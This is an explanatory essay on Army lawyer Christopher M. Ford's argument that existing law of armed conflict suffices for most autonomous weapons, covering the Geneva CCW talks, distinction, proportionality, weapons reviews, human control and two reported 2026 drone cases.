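# Christopher M. Ford on Banning Autonomous Weapons and on Human Control

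## Who Ford is and what the Geneva talks were about

Christopher M. Ford is a United States Army lawyer who has argued that the existing law of armed conflict is enough to govern most autonomous weapons. This law, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, is the body of rules on how armies may fight. Most lawyers define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human involvement once someone activates it. For more than a decade, a coalition of non-governmental organisations has asked states to ban such weapons by treaty before anyone fields them, and diplomats have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2014. Ford spoke at those talks in April 2016, as a lieutenant colonel, and set out his position at length in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), an article in the *South Carolina Law Review*.

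Ford practiced military law before he wrote about autonomous weapons. According to *Lt. Col. Chris Ford*, his author page on the legal website Just Security, he earned his law degree at the University of South Carolina in 2002 and entered active duty in January 2003. He was a brigade's legal adviser in Baghdad from 2004 to 2005, then taught at West Point, and later advised a special operations task force in the Philippines. By 2016 he was a military professor at the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law, part of the US Naval War College. A later biography, *Chris Ford* (2025), lists him as a colonel, general counsel of Army Futures Command, and former deputy legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He also edited *Complex Battlespaces*, a book on the law of modern warfare, with Winston S. Williams of West Point.

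Ford's publications note that he wrote about autonomous weapons in a personal capacity. The notes matter because his conclusion is close to his government's. The United States has told the Geneva meetings since 2016 that existing law already provides the framework for these weapons, as another Army lawyer, Major Bryan Jack, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*. Christopher M. Ford is not Christopher A. Ford, the State Department official who wrote *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020).

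### The Geneva meetings, 2014 to 2016

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. The UN Human Rights Council took up the question first, in May 2013. That November, the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to discuss it, less than a year after the coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), formed.

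Three informal meetings followed, one each spring. They were informal in that governments and invited experts exchanged views and the chair wrote a report, but nobody negotiated a treaty text. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016), attendance rose from 87 states in 2014 to 90 in 2015 and 94 in 2016. Wareham coordinated the campaign, so her account is partisan, but she based it on the posted statements and on notes that colleagues took in the room.

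Ford was one of 34 outside speakers in 2016. He spoke on 13 April, the day set aside for legal questions. He discussed the weapons review, a state's legal examination of a new weapon before it is used. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews. According to Wareham's summary, he recommended best practices for them, including questions that reviewers should ask about autonomy and testing.

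The campaign instead wanted a preemptive ban, a treaty prohibition that states adopt before the weapon is in general use. Its members asked for human control over target selection and every individual attack, and saw prohibition as the way to keep it. Costa Rica told the 2016 meeting that states had preemptively banned blinding lasers. In his article, Ford used the campaign's count of fourteen states supporting a ban: Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council is on the list. All five belong to the CCW, which works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a ban there.

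A few days after the meeting, Ford wrote it up for Just Security with Chris Jenks of the SMU Dedman School of Law in Dallas, who had also spoken there. Their report, *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), found that all four issues the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey had listed as open after the first meeting in 2014 were still open.

Definitions took up the most time. Delegates argued more about whether to define autonomy than about how, and some civil society groups opposed trying because seeking an agreed definition might bog down the talks. A number of states held that some human control was critical to lawful use, but they could not agree on how much, what kind, or what to call it. Ten states stressed the need for a clear framework of accountability, though Ford and Jenks noted that most delegates who used the word "accountability" did not explain it.

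States came closest to agreeing on weapons reviews. At least fourteen, including Russia and the United States, endorsed reviews as critical to lawful use. China doubted that a country's own review could settle what international law permits, and India questioned whether reviews did any good. According to Wareham, India also asked the reviewing states how often they had rejected a weapon. That question is awkward for anyone who, like Ford, relies largely on existing procedures.

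The week ended with a recommendation to move to formal talks. On 16 December 2016 the CCW's review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to all the treaty's parties. Abramson (2017) reported in *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban* that Russia had called formal discussion premature but did not block the decision.

### Three rules about attacks

Much of the legal argument depends on three rules in the 1977 protocol. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Ford treats its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. He applies these rules equally to wars between states and wars against armed groups.

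Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, and not at civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on a soldier in uniform but not on the farmer in the next field. A school is a civilian object, but it loses that status when soldiers start shooting from its windows.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Destroying an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sentry on the roof would break the rule. Ford points out that only *excessive* harm is unlawful, so the rule does not require an even balance. It does not apply where no civilian person or object is at risk.

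The rule on precautions in attack requires the attacker to verify the target, take constant care to spare civilians, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A drone crew about to hit a lone supply truck must hold fire if a crowded school bus pulls up beside it.

The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* uses the example of a loitering munition, which circles until it finds something to strike, to show where the legal difficulty lies. The munition may hit its target hours or days after activation and miles from the launch site, when the scene that the people who launched it had judged may no longer exist. A human crew, by contrast, can see changes such as a bus arriving.

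### What counts as autonomous

How far a weapon raises such problems depends on what it does by itself, and Ford thinks the usual vocabulary describes this badly. He starts from the common definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human involvement. The US and British defence ministries use versions of this in their policies, and Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, uses one in its work. The two sides therefore share a definition, but each part of it is unclear.

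"Select" ordinarily means to choose from a group. If programmers give a machine two predetermined targets and it attacks one, it is unclear whether the machine has selected anything, or whether the answer would change if they gave it 500. In its directive on autonomy, the Pentagon tries to clarify the word by excluding weapons whose individual targets, or specific target groups, a human operator has already selected. Ford finds that this leaves a similar problem, because an operator may tell a machine to attack "threats" of a kind that programmers defined long before, and it is then hard to say who selected the particular object that the machine hits.

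"Engage" could refer to the moment someone switches the system on, the period in which it is picking targets, or the moment it applies force. Ford, like most commentators, takes it to mean the last. That reading excludes remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper, because a person decides what they fire at and when. It also excludes autonomous functions unrelated to targeting, such as navigation.

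"Without human involvement" is the worst of the three, because people program every machine. Ford's example is Aegis, a combat system on warships that can engage threats automatically or leave the decision to an operator. Even when the operator decides, the system has found the target and supplied all the data the operator relies on. Ford asks whether that person is adding anything or "just pressing a button".

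Ford also addresses the older question of how an autonomous machine differs from an automatic one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had proposed that automatic systems work in structured settings and autonomous ones in open, changing settings. Ford rejects this because either kind can operate in either setting. He prefers an idea from aerospace engineering, that an automated system follows a script while an autonomous one makes its own choices. He concludes that the real difference is predictability. Commanders may be able to count on either machine to destroy a tank, but they cannot readily foresee the steps the autonomous one will take.

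A yes-or-no definition cannot cover all this, so Ford treats autonomy as a matter of degree that can vary between parts of the same weapon. He uses the American strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop", which breaks any decision into four functions: observe (gather data), orient (make sense of it), decide, and act. Ford then sets out four levels of automation across these functions.

| Level and examples | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
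|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I.** Short-range artillery such as the M114 howitzer | A person directs the search; a computer collects raw data | A person analyses, with computer help | A person ranks targets and picks time and place | The computer executes on command |
| **II.** Cruise missiles, Paladin artillery, the Abrams tank | The computer gathers data at a person's direction | The computer applies set criteria, with human input at the time | The computer ranks targets; a person must approve | The computer executes after approval |
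| **III.** Phalanx, Patriot in automatic mode, Harpy | The computer gathers data by set criteria | The computer applies set criteria, with no human input at the time | The computer ranks targets and picks time and place within set limits | The computer fires within set limits, in a generally predictable way |
| **IV.** None in existence, according to Ford | The computer gathers data undirected and reports to nobody | Analysis is unseen and unpredictable | Targeting is unseen and unpredictable | Time and place may be unpredictable |

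Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and Harpy is an Israeli weapon that seeks out radars. In Ford's view, the concerns of ban supporters can arise only at the top two levels of the "decide" and "act" columns. The Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, can navigate and refuel autonomously without raising any issue under the rules on attacks.

The chart is more useful than the one-line definition, but it has flaws. Ford calls level IV "fully automated" even though its machines are unpredictable, and he had just used predictability to separate automated machines from autonomous ones. There is also a wide gap between levels III and IV. A weapon that keeps its operators informed but picks targets in ways they cannot foresee has to be placed at level III for some functions and level IV for others. Jenks had told the Geneva meeting that attempts to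 quantify levels of autonomy were unhelpful and that states should look at the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets.

Sixteen states, including the United States and Russia, affirmed at the 2016 meeting that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This is true of level IV in the table but much harder to maintain for level III, because Phalanx and Harpy select and attack targets themselves once somebody has switched them on. Britain avoided the difficulty by saying that "existing highly automated weapons" should not be part of the discussion and reserving the term "lethal autonomous weapons" for machines able to understand a commander's intent. Japan asked whether anyone needed a fully autonomous system that might slip out of its operators' command. A ban on level IV alone might affect armies very little, whereas one that included level III would cover weapons they already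 own.

### The thesis and its limits

Ford calls all of these "autonomy enabled weapons" because he regards autonomy as a capability made up of several technologies rather than a technology in itself. He therefore argues that whether autonomous weapons as a class comply with the law is "fundamentally the wrong question", since answering it would mean judging machines that nobody has yet described. Lawyers can assess a particular system in a particular use, and the answer may differ from one use to the next.

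Ford's main claim is that the existing law of armed conflict is sufficient to keep the use of "most types" of these weapons lawful. That law still forbids some uses, such as deploying a weapon on a crowded battlefield where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. In the opening pages of his article, Ford claims more boldly, and without qualification, that the current framework is sufficient to regulate "the new technology," but he should be judged by his later, more careful wording.

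Ford qualifies this claim in two ways. He says only "most types", so he concedes that the law may not be enough for some weapons. Level IV is the obvious candidate, since a reviewer can hardly certify a machine whose steps are all unseen and unpredictable. He also calls the law adequate only for systems that "currently exist or will likely exist in the near future", and he wrote that in 2017 without saying how many years he meant.

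## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the rules on attacks

Whether existing law is enough depends first on whether people can use autonomous weapons while obeying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Ford argues that distinction is difficult only when a weapon picks its own targets in a place where civilians, civilian objects, or wounded or surrendering soldiers may be present. A fully autonomous weapon that stays over an empty stretch of desert would not raise the issue.

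Elsewhere he expects trouble when the surroundings change during a long deployment or are too complex for the weapon's technology.

### Soldiers, civilians and civilians who fight

Uniformed soldiers are relatively easy for an autonomous weapon to identify. The law requires armed forces to make themselves distinguishable from civilians, so programmers can have a weapon look for uniforms or insignia. Ford cites a 2016 New York Times report on American tests in which an autonomous drone distinguished soldiers from civilians.

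Many objects are also easy to classify. A tank is military by nature and a strategic bridge is military by location, and staff can program both in advance. Classification is harder when an object's status depends on its current use, because a school that officers have turned into a headquarters still looks like a school. Future use is harder still. If the enemy starts diverting all its aluminium to military purposes, the metal may become a lawful target, but Ford doubts that a weapon could determine this unless people supplied the information.

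Civilians who join the fighting are the hard case among people. They lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and have a link to the conflict between the parties. Lawyers widely accept that test but disagree about when participation starts and stops. The Red Cross includes preparation and the journey to and from the act, while the United States treats people as targets until they have permanently stopped taking part. A programmer would have to choose between these views. If a farmer acting alone buries a bomb on Monday and plans to bury another on Friday, then at Wednesday's market he is a protected civilian under the Red Cross view and a lawful target under the American one.

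Ford thinks the problem can be solved and offers a design. An autonomous weapon monitors a road with a radar that can detect a person digging and a spectrograph that can detect the chemical signature of explosives. Its programmers allow it to attack when it detects both and no one else is present. If there are bystanders, it can follow the suspect and attack once the suspect is alone, because the Red Cross counts the journey home as participation in hostilities until the person has "physically separated from the operation".

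A civilian bomb-disposal worker is a useful test of this design, though the example is not Ford's. The radar detects the worker kneeling and digging at the roadside, the spectrograph detects the bomb in the hole, and nobody else is near because clearance crews keep bystanders well back. Every condition is met, so the weapon kills a civilian who was making the road safe. More accurate sensors would not help, because these readings are correct. The worker and the bomber differ in intent, which neither instrument measures. If crews dig up bombs on that road as often as insurgents bury them, about half the people the weapon fires at will be protected civilians.

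### Four ways to keep a weapon lawful

Ford lists four methods that commanders can use to comply with the rules, not all of which depend on the weapon's sensors. Sophistication means fielding a weapon good enough to identify direct participants in hostilities with reasonable certainty. Restriction means limiting the weapon's area, running time or types of target so that it never has to identify them. With updates, people identify the participants and send that information to the weapon. With human involvement, an operator controls or oversees the weapon while it is in use.

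Any of several measures might save the bomb-disposal worker. A more capable weapon might watch for longer and distinguish digging up a bomb from burying one. A commander could keep the weapon off roads where crews are working, headquarters could send it the crews' positions, or an operator could check the image before the weapon fires.

Ford concedes that the last two methods, updates and human involvement, may mean the weapon is no longer autonomous, particularly where the control is significant. This concession weakens his case more than he acknowledges. He expects most weapons to combine the methods, and his example is a weapon that works in a small area and attacks only targets that an operator has supplied from current intelligence. Under the Pentagon's definition, that weapon is not autonomous because a person selected the targets, so its lawfulness is not evidence that machines that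 select their own targets can be lawful. Some updates don't have this effect. For example, telling the weapon where the clearance crews are still leaves the choice of target to the machine.

A weapon that chooses its own targets therefore depends mostly on sophistication and restriction to obey the rules. In 2017, enough sophistication for the hard cases was still only hoped for, and restriction works by keeping the weapon away from those cases. Ford's argument holds for weapons with some autonomous functions, which is how he frames it. It is a weaker answer to campaigners, who worry mainly about a machine choosing human targets among civilians with nobody checking.

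### How certain a weapon must be

Under the 1977 protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools. The United States denies that these presumptions bind it as customary law, though its manual requires decisions to be made in good faith and based on more than "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

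The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a report for the Pentagon that programmers could make a machine account for doubt with an "ethical governor", software that keeps a weapon's actions within preset limits. The simplest version would allow an attack only at 100 percent certainty. But sensors hardly ever provide that, so the weapon would hardly ever fire, and the law requires only reasonable certainty. Ford admits that nobody knows how to express reasonable certainty as a number.

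The gap matters more for machines than for soldiers, because a soldier can act reasonably without naming a percentage, while a weapon needs someone to set its threshold, whether at 90 percent or 99. That person makes a legal judgment months before the attack, about targets nobody has seen.

### Weighing harm against advantage

The proportionality rule compares expected harm to civilians with expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Ford expects machines to be good at estimating the harm to civilians. American doctrine already estimates it from data on weapons' effects, the strength of nearby buildings and past records of when civilians are present, and computers are good at this sort of work. But past records can miss what is happening at the time of an attack. A model may include the fact that a market is usually empty at dawn but not that a funeral is being held there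 that morning.

Military advantage is harder to judge because it depends on the state of the battle at the time of the attack. Destroying one unarmed bridging vehicle on a large battlefield achieves little, but it achieves a great deal if hundreds of enemy vehicles are about to cross a river on it.

Ford gives an example with three enemy battalions, A, B and C, each with 58 tanks, and an autonomous weapon assigned to each battalion. The commander makes the destruction of A the main effort, so the weapons start with a higher value for a tank in A than for one in B or C. That value affects how much civilian harm an attack may legally cause. As the 174 tanks dwindle, each remaining tank becomes more important, so heavy losses in B raise the value of every tank left in A. The weapon assigned to A cannot detect those losses and still uses the values loaded beforehand.

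The same four methods apply. The weapons could share data or count losses across the battlefield. The commander could send one out to destroy five tanks and return before the values have time to shift. Operators could send the weapon data on losses, or keep it under supervision.

In Ford's version the outdated value is too low, so the weapon would accept less civilian harm than the law allows. But a tank's value can also fall. If B and C collapse and the enemy begins to surrender, a tank in A may be worth very little, and a weapon still using the morning's figure could kill civilians for a military advantage that no longer exists.

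The international lawyer Marco Sassóli, whom Ford quotes, wrote in 2014 that weapons that stay fully autonomous for considerable periods could not apply proportionality unless "constantly updated about military operations and plans". He regards this as the most serious legal argument against such weapons. Ford accepts that long deployments will probably need updates but denies that the updates must be constant. The value of an enemy headquarters, for instance, stays much the same throughout a battle.

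That reply is right about headquarters, but it does not address the difficult case. Planners usually know about a headquarters in advance, and Ford says elsewhere in the article that a weapon sent against a particular target is arguably not autonomous. Sassóli's point matters for weapons that search for moving targets over hours or days, and Ford largely agrees with him there. They also agree that using a weapon is unlawful where it cannot meet the rule.

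### Care that continues after launch

Ford places the duty to take precautions on the tactical commander who orders the weapon's activation, the staff who plan and carry out the order, and anyone higher up with the information and authority to stop the attack. "Constant care" has to continue after launch, so a commander may not verify everything at the start and then ignore the weapon while it loiters for months. If a cruise missile has a video feed and an abort command, its operator must watch the feed and call the missile off when the balance of harm and advantage changes significantly.

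Ford also thinks a commander may legally leave these precautions to the weapon, given reasonable certainty that it can take them. This condition is hard to meet, however, because the weapon would have to track military advantage, which he has just described as difficult for machines.

### Weapons reviews and the Harpy example

Weapons reviews are central to the argument because a commander can be reasonably certain only about a tested weapon. Reviewers first ask whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, either because it causes unnecessary suffering or because nobody can aim it or control its effects. Ford thinks autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful on either ground. Reviewers then have the harder task of judging the weapon in the circumstances in which soldiers will normally use it.

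Machine learning complicates this. Engineers train a system to recognise tanks by giving it huge numbers of labelled pictures, and wrong labels produce wrong results. Even correctly labelled pictures can mislead the system. If all the tanks in them stand in woodland, it may learn to treat the trees as part of what identifies a tank, and then miss a tank in the desert. The fault in such a case is in the training, and Ford notes that nothing has malfunctioned.

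His other example is Harpy, the radar-seeking weapon. Suppose that in dry, sunny weather it can distinguish its military target from civilian objects 98 percent of the time. We can't infer from that result how well it would perform at night, in rain or in fog. Unlike a bullet, a weapon full of sensors may work differently in the dark.

Even in sunshine, the 98 percent accuracy figure would need careful interpretation. If the weapon encounters 1,000 radars, of which 20 are military, and misjudges 2 percent of each kind, it will attack about 20 military radars and about 20 civilian ones, so about half its strikes will be mistakes. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how accurate the weapon is and what else is likely to be in the area.

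Testing in bad weather remains a gap in published research. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that several video collections used to test drone-tracking software contained only footage from clear conditions. Armies may have better unpublished data.

Ford proposes reviewing a weapon at three points: when it moves from research to development, before it enters service, and periodically afterwards, based on how it has performed. The reviewers should include people who understand the tests, and should state the conditions for which they approve the weapon and what the person and the machine each do. They should also ask whether every copy has had the same training and whether the weapon keeps learning in the field. That last question may be the most important, because learning can make the weapon different from the one the reviewers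 examined.

These proposals are sensible, but they depend on governments carrying them out. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, many states conduct no weapons reviews, and few if any conduct them openly.

### The argument from human judgment

The critics' deeper objection is that no amount of testing will enable autonomous weapons to obey the rules. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in a 2012 article, which Ford cites, that obeying them requires inherently human judgment. Human Rights Watch argues that when fighters wear no uniform, distinction depends on reading intentions from cues such as tone of voice and body language, which people can do because they identify with other people. It also argues that proportionality requires judgment at the time of the attack, when no human is involved, so a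 commander's judgment at launch cannot replace it.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI for three decades, gave the most careful version of this argument in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a paper for the Geneva meeting where Ford spoke. She argued that nobody has a definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1977 protocol doesn't provide one, because it essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. In her account, military rules work because soldiers interpret them on the spot, using an awareness of the situation that the rules cannot spell out, whereas a machine's designers must specify the conditions for action unambiguously. Recognizing a uniform is not enough either, since the attacker must also tell wounded or surrendering soldiers from those who pose a threat.

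Suchman also doubts that testing could close the gap. Following David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, she argues that simulated tests can show that software follows its specification, but cannot guarantee that the specification fits the conditions the software will meet. Enemies also work hard to create conditions that it does not fit.

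Machine learning weakens part of this objection. Engineers no longer have to define a tank, because a system can learn to recognize one from labeled examples. But somebody has to label the examples, and a photograph of a person digging beside a road does not show whether that person is a civilian or a bomber. The objection is therefore strongest where status depends on intention, which is also where Ford expects the most difficulty.

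The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Suchman sets aside defensive weapons that fire at uncrewed threats, and she allows that machines may discriminate well in narrowly constrained settings. Ford accepts that a battlefield may be too cluttered for an autonomous weapon to be lawful there. They disagree about whether a commander can make the necessary judgments in advance, by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. This seems plausible for a patch of desert the size of a minefield, but in a city the commander would have to know beforehand who will be in the street. Human Rights Watch also worries that a desperate army will not keep its weapons to the narrow uses for which lawyers approved them.

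### Two cases from 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described the machine-vision drones in Ukraine as unable to distinguish targets independently. A strike on 6 July 2026 suggests that this has begun to change. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had directed the drone to the station and left it to select its final target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times. Its software could reportedly recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

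Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence of autonomy, which comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The drone had no antennas, and the group of about six it flew in transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer holding images of the terrain and code for recognising targets. Ukraine is a party to the war and so not a neutral source, but reporters photographed the same type of computer in the wreckage of two similar drones.

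The drone apparently failed at steering, so the strike does not prove that a machine mistook civilians for soldiers. It is better evidence about whether restrictions protect civilians, since three died even though the operators had limited the drone to one place and one kind of object. A propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. Its status depends on who uses the fuel, which the drone could not determine by recognising the tank. Without an antenna, the drone could not receive an order to abort if people came near. On Ford's account of precautions, the commander would have needed reasonable certainty that the drone could protect civilians itself, and nothing in the reports suggests that it could.

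Ford wrote that highly autonomous weapons operated in uncluttered places such as the open sea, against obvious targets such as incoming missiles. He also assumed that autonomous weapons would be technically sophisticated. But the computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars, and the drones were flying into a city. His conditions for lawful use still make sense for these drones, but his description of autonomous weapons is out of date.

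Armies' tests also fall short of what Ford wanted. InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (September 2026) reported on a Ukrainian defence ministry trial of seven drones with automatic guidance. Each had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured target from at least 500 metres and hit it without help from the pilot. A drone needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven did. The ministry stressed that a human still decides to attack.

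This was a procurement trial, and Ukraine may examine the legal questions separately. But three attempts reveal little about reliability, because a drone that hits its target only half the time would pass such a trial half the time. The reported criteria also cover only whether the drone hits the vehicle, so the testers would have to put a civilian lorry on the same road to learn anything about distinction.

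## How much human control the law requires

Nearly everyone at the Geneva talks agrees that people should control their weapons, but Ford noticed some confusion about whether existing law already requires this or it is only good policy. The difference matters because a government can rewrite its own policy but is bound by a legal duty until the law changes. Campaigners also have less need of a treaty to create the duty if it already exists.

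Ford thinks the law requires control. The 1977 protocol outlaws weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", and he cites a dictionary to read "directed" as "controlled". He also argues that the duties to take precautions and to cancel unlawful attacks presuppose some control, since nobody can call off a weapon they can't control.

The appeal to the dictionary is weak because the definition Ford cites, to "control the operations of", fits directing a company. The protocol is about directing a weapon *at* something, which is closer to aiming. A rifleman directs a bullet at a soldier and has no control over it a moment later. The rule also concerns what a weapon is capable of, so a weapon satisfies it if people can aim it, however they use it in a particular case.

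The duty to cancel goes further, but Ford notes in a footnote that Britain, when it ratified the protocol, declared that this duty falls only on people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". If a weapon has no radio link, nobody has that possibility. On the British reading, an operator with an abort button must use it, but the army does not have to fit one. The duty of constant care fills part of this gap, since it continues after launch.

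Whether the law requires human control over every attack or only over the weapon's deployment depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a weapon launched in the morning destroys six vehicles by evening. If the whole sortie is one attack, the commander made the required decision at launch, but if the strike on each vehicle is a separate attack, someone may have to make six decisions.

Ford leans towards the first view. He cites William Boothby, a writer on weapons law, who argued that people who start an autonomous sortie have "decided upon" the attacks that follow, and must therefore satisfy themselves beforehand that the choices they leave to the weapon are lawful. Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the protocol's provision on weapons reviews, took the opposite view in its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016).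 It argued that the law addresses human beings who make decisions about individual attacks, and that it no longer works in the same way if machines make those decisions. The protocol's article on precautions doesn't settle the matter, because it refers to those who "plan or decide upon an attack" without specifying how many targets one attack may include.

Ford's legal argument supports the conclusion that commanders must be able to aim the weapon, keep it within lawful limits, and stop it when they have the means. It doesn't show that a person must approve each strike, and Ford doesn't claim that it does.

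### Three phrases for the human role

The NGO Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, written for the 2016 Geneva meeting, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes identify two premises behind the phrase. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense.

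Hardly anyone in Geneva disputes the opinion in the first premise. The second premise is more demanding because it makes control depend on what the operator understands. Ford raises a similar doubt about the Aegis operator who relies entirely on the system's own data.

Article 36 concluded that accepting the need for human control necessarily means banning lethal autonomous weapons. But it defined these weapons as those that operate without the necessary control, so the ban follows from the definition. It is still unclear which weapons the ban would cover. Phalanx, a ship's gun, might be legal or illegal depending on how much human control one thinks it needs.

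The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". In the American opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Michael Meier (2016) argued that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand, and that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use, well beyond the decision to engage a target.

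The first reason counts equally against the American phrase, since "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful". The second is better, because an engineer who decides what the weapon will recognise as a tank, or a commander who chooses the valley it searches, may shape an attack more than an operator with two seconds to approve it. But the American phrase sets no minimum for human judgment at the moment of attack, so a government could rely mostly on judgments people made years earlier. Article 36 also pointed out that judgment implies some control. A commander who realises that an attack has become unlawful needs a way to act on that judgment.

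Britain had the same complaints about "meaningful human control" and proposed an "intelligent partnership" between human and machine. It thought a fully autonomous system was impractical, if not impossible, and that designers should combine people and computers because they have different strengths and weaknesses. This is reasonable design advice, but it gives lawyers no test for whether the human in a particular partnership has too little to do.

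Ford reports the American wording and the reasons for it without adopting the phrase. He offers his own analysis of control instead.

### Control by hand and control by program

Ford distinguishes physical control from control through software. A crew controls a 120 mm mortar entirely by hand. The Paladin, a self-propelled gun, combines both kinds of control, since a soldier drives it while a computer calculates the firing data and aims the barrel. A cyber weapon has no physical form, so people control it only through its programming. Ford argues that greater sophistication changes the kind of control without reducing the amount. He compares this to the move from punch cards to modern software, which let people with less expertise operate computers.

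In Ford's view, the law does not distinguish between control a person exercises directly and control programmed in advance. A wire-guided missile that a soldier steers by hand and a Tomahawk cruise missile that follows a program can both be under adequate control. Ford's conditions are that programmers can express the necessary control in software and that the system works with reasonable certainty in the environment where it is used.

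Ford's main example is the Phalanx gun. An operator who knows the gun and its surroundings programs what it may engage and when, and the gun then fires automatically at an incoming missile that meets those criteria. Ford says the operator "entirely" controls what it engages, which is too strong, because the operator supplies only a description and the gun fires at whatever fits it. At sea, describing the target is almost as good as choosing it, because few things other than a missile fly fast and straight at a warship. It is much less good on a road where a bomber and a bomb-disposal worker fit the same description.

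Ford adds that any control has two preconditions. The first is a skilled operator. He cites a RAND Corporation study of crews for the Patriot air-defence system, in which soldiers with higher test scores lost fewer of the assets they were defending, destroyed more hostile aircraft and wasted fewer missiles. He infers that such crews are also less likely to shoot down a civilian aircraft. This is plausible, although the results he quotes don't measure it.

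The second precondition is an effective interface that lets the operator make the weapon do what he or she intends. The operator and machine also need a shared understanding of the goal. Ford cites the US Defense Science Board's description of aviation accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing and climb away.

Ford also writes that a user cannot exert control if the weapon is out of communication or too far away. Taken literally, this contradicts his point about programmed control, because he counts a missile as controlled even when nobody can redirect it after launch. He could avoid the contradiction by requiring the interface only while people are setting the weapon's limits, but then the precondition offers no protection if circumstances change after that. This is a practical problem. An article in War on the Rocks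 argues that American forces need autonomous weapons because they may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

### A weapon left active for months

Once both preconditions hold, people control a weapon through effects, space and time. A bomber's crew controls an unguided bomb by choosing its size, where to drop it and when. Ford thinks the same three dimensions apply to an autonomous weapon. He notes that the point isn't new and cites Peter Asaro, who used it in an article arguing for a ban.

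Ford uses the cruise missile as an example of control through space. A missile fired from 1,000 miles away may be more accurate than an artillery shell fired from ten, because somebody has programmed where it will strike, so distance alone doesn't remove control. But the missile's programmer enters the location of a target that people have already chosen, while the user of a weapon that searches for targets enters a boundary and a description, which determine much less about what it will strike.

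Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol an area ten kilometres square for 90 days and lets it attack armoured vehicles. She controls its effects by choosing a small warhead and its location by setting the boundary. About once a week, a civilian lorry crosses the area with a wrecked armoured vehicle on its trailer. A one-hour patrol would have roughly a 0.6 percent chance of coinciding with a crossing, but a 90-day patrol would coincide with about thirteen, and any of them could end in an attack on the lorry. The same boundary and warhead therefore protect the driver far less over 90 days than over one hour.

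Ford accepts that a long deployment leaves a weapon "unconstrained from a temporal perspective". He proposes programming it to operate only in short, set periods. At one hour a day, the weapon on the 90-day patrol would be active for about 0.5 crossings on average, which is a great improvement. But on day 80 it would still be acting on what its commander knew on day 1. By then the front may have moved and families may have camped inside the boundary. None of the three dimensions measures the age of the commander's information, which matters as much as the length of the patrol.

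Ford's points about updates and constant care make up for some of this. Together they mean that an army could lawfully leave this weapon unsupervised among civilians for three months only if the army was reasonably certain that the weapon could take the precautions itself.

### Whether anyone understands the attack

Supporters of meaningful human control object that if people only set limits in advance, nobody may understand the particular attack. In comments on a later Geneva draft, Article 36 (2024) noted that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or exactly when and where it will apply force. In the patrol example, the reviewer may have tested the weapon properly and the commander may have drawn a sensible boundary, but nobody has thought about this lorry and its driver before the weapon hits them.

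Ford's account works well where the setting is simple and time is short. Singapore's delegate made a similar point at the last Geneva session of 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, saying that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Limits set in advance are the only control available there, and a commander can predict what the weapon will probably meet.

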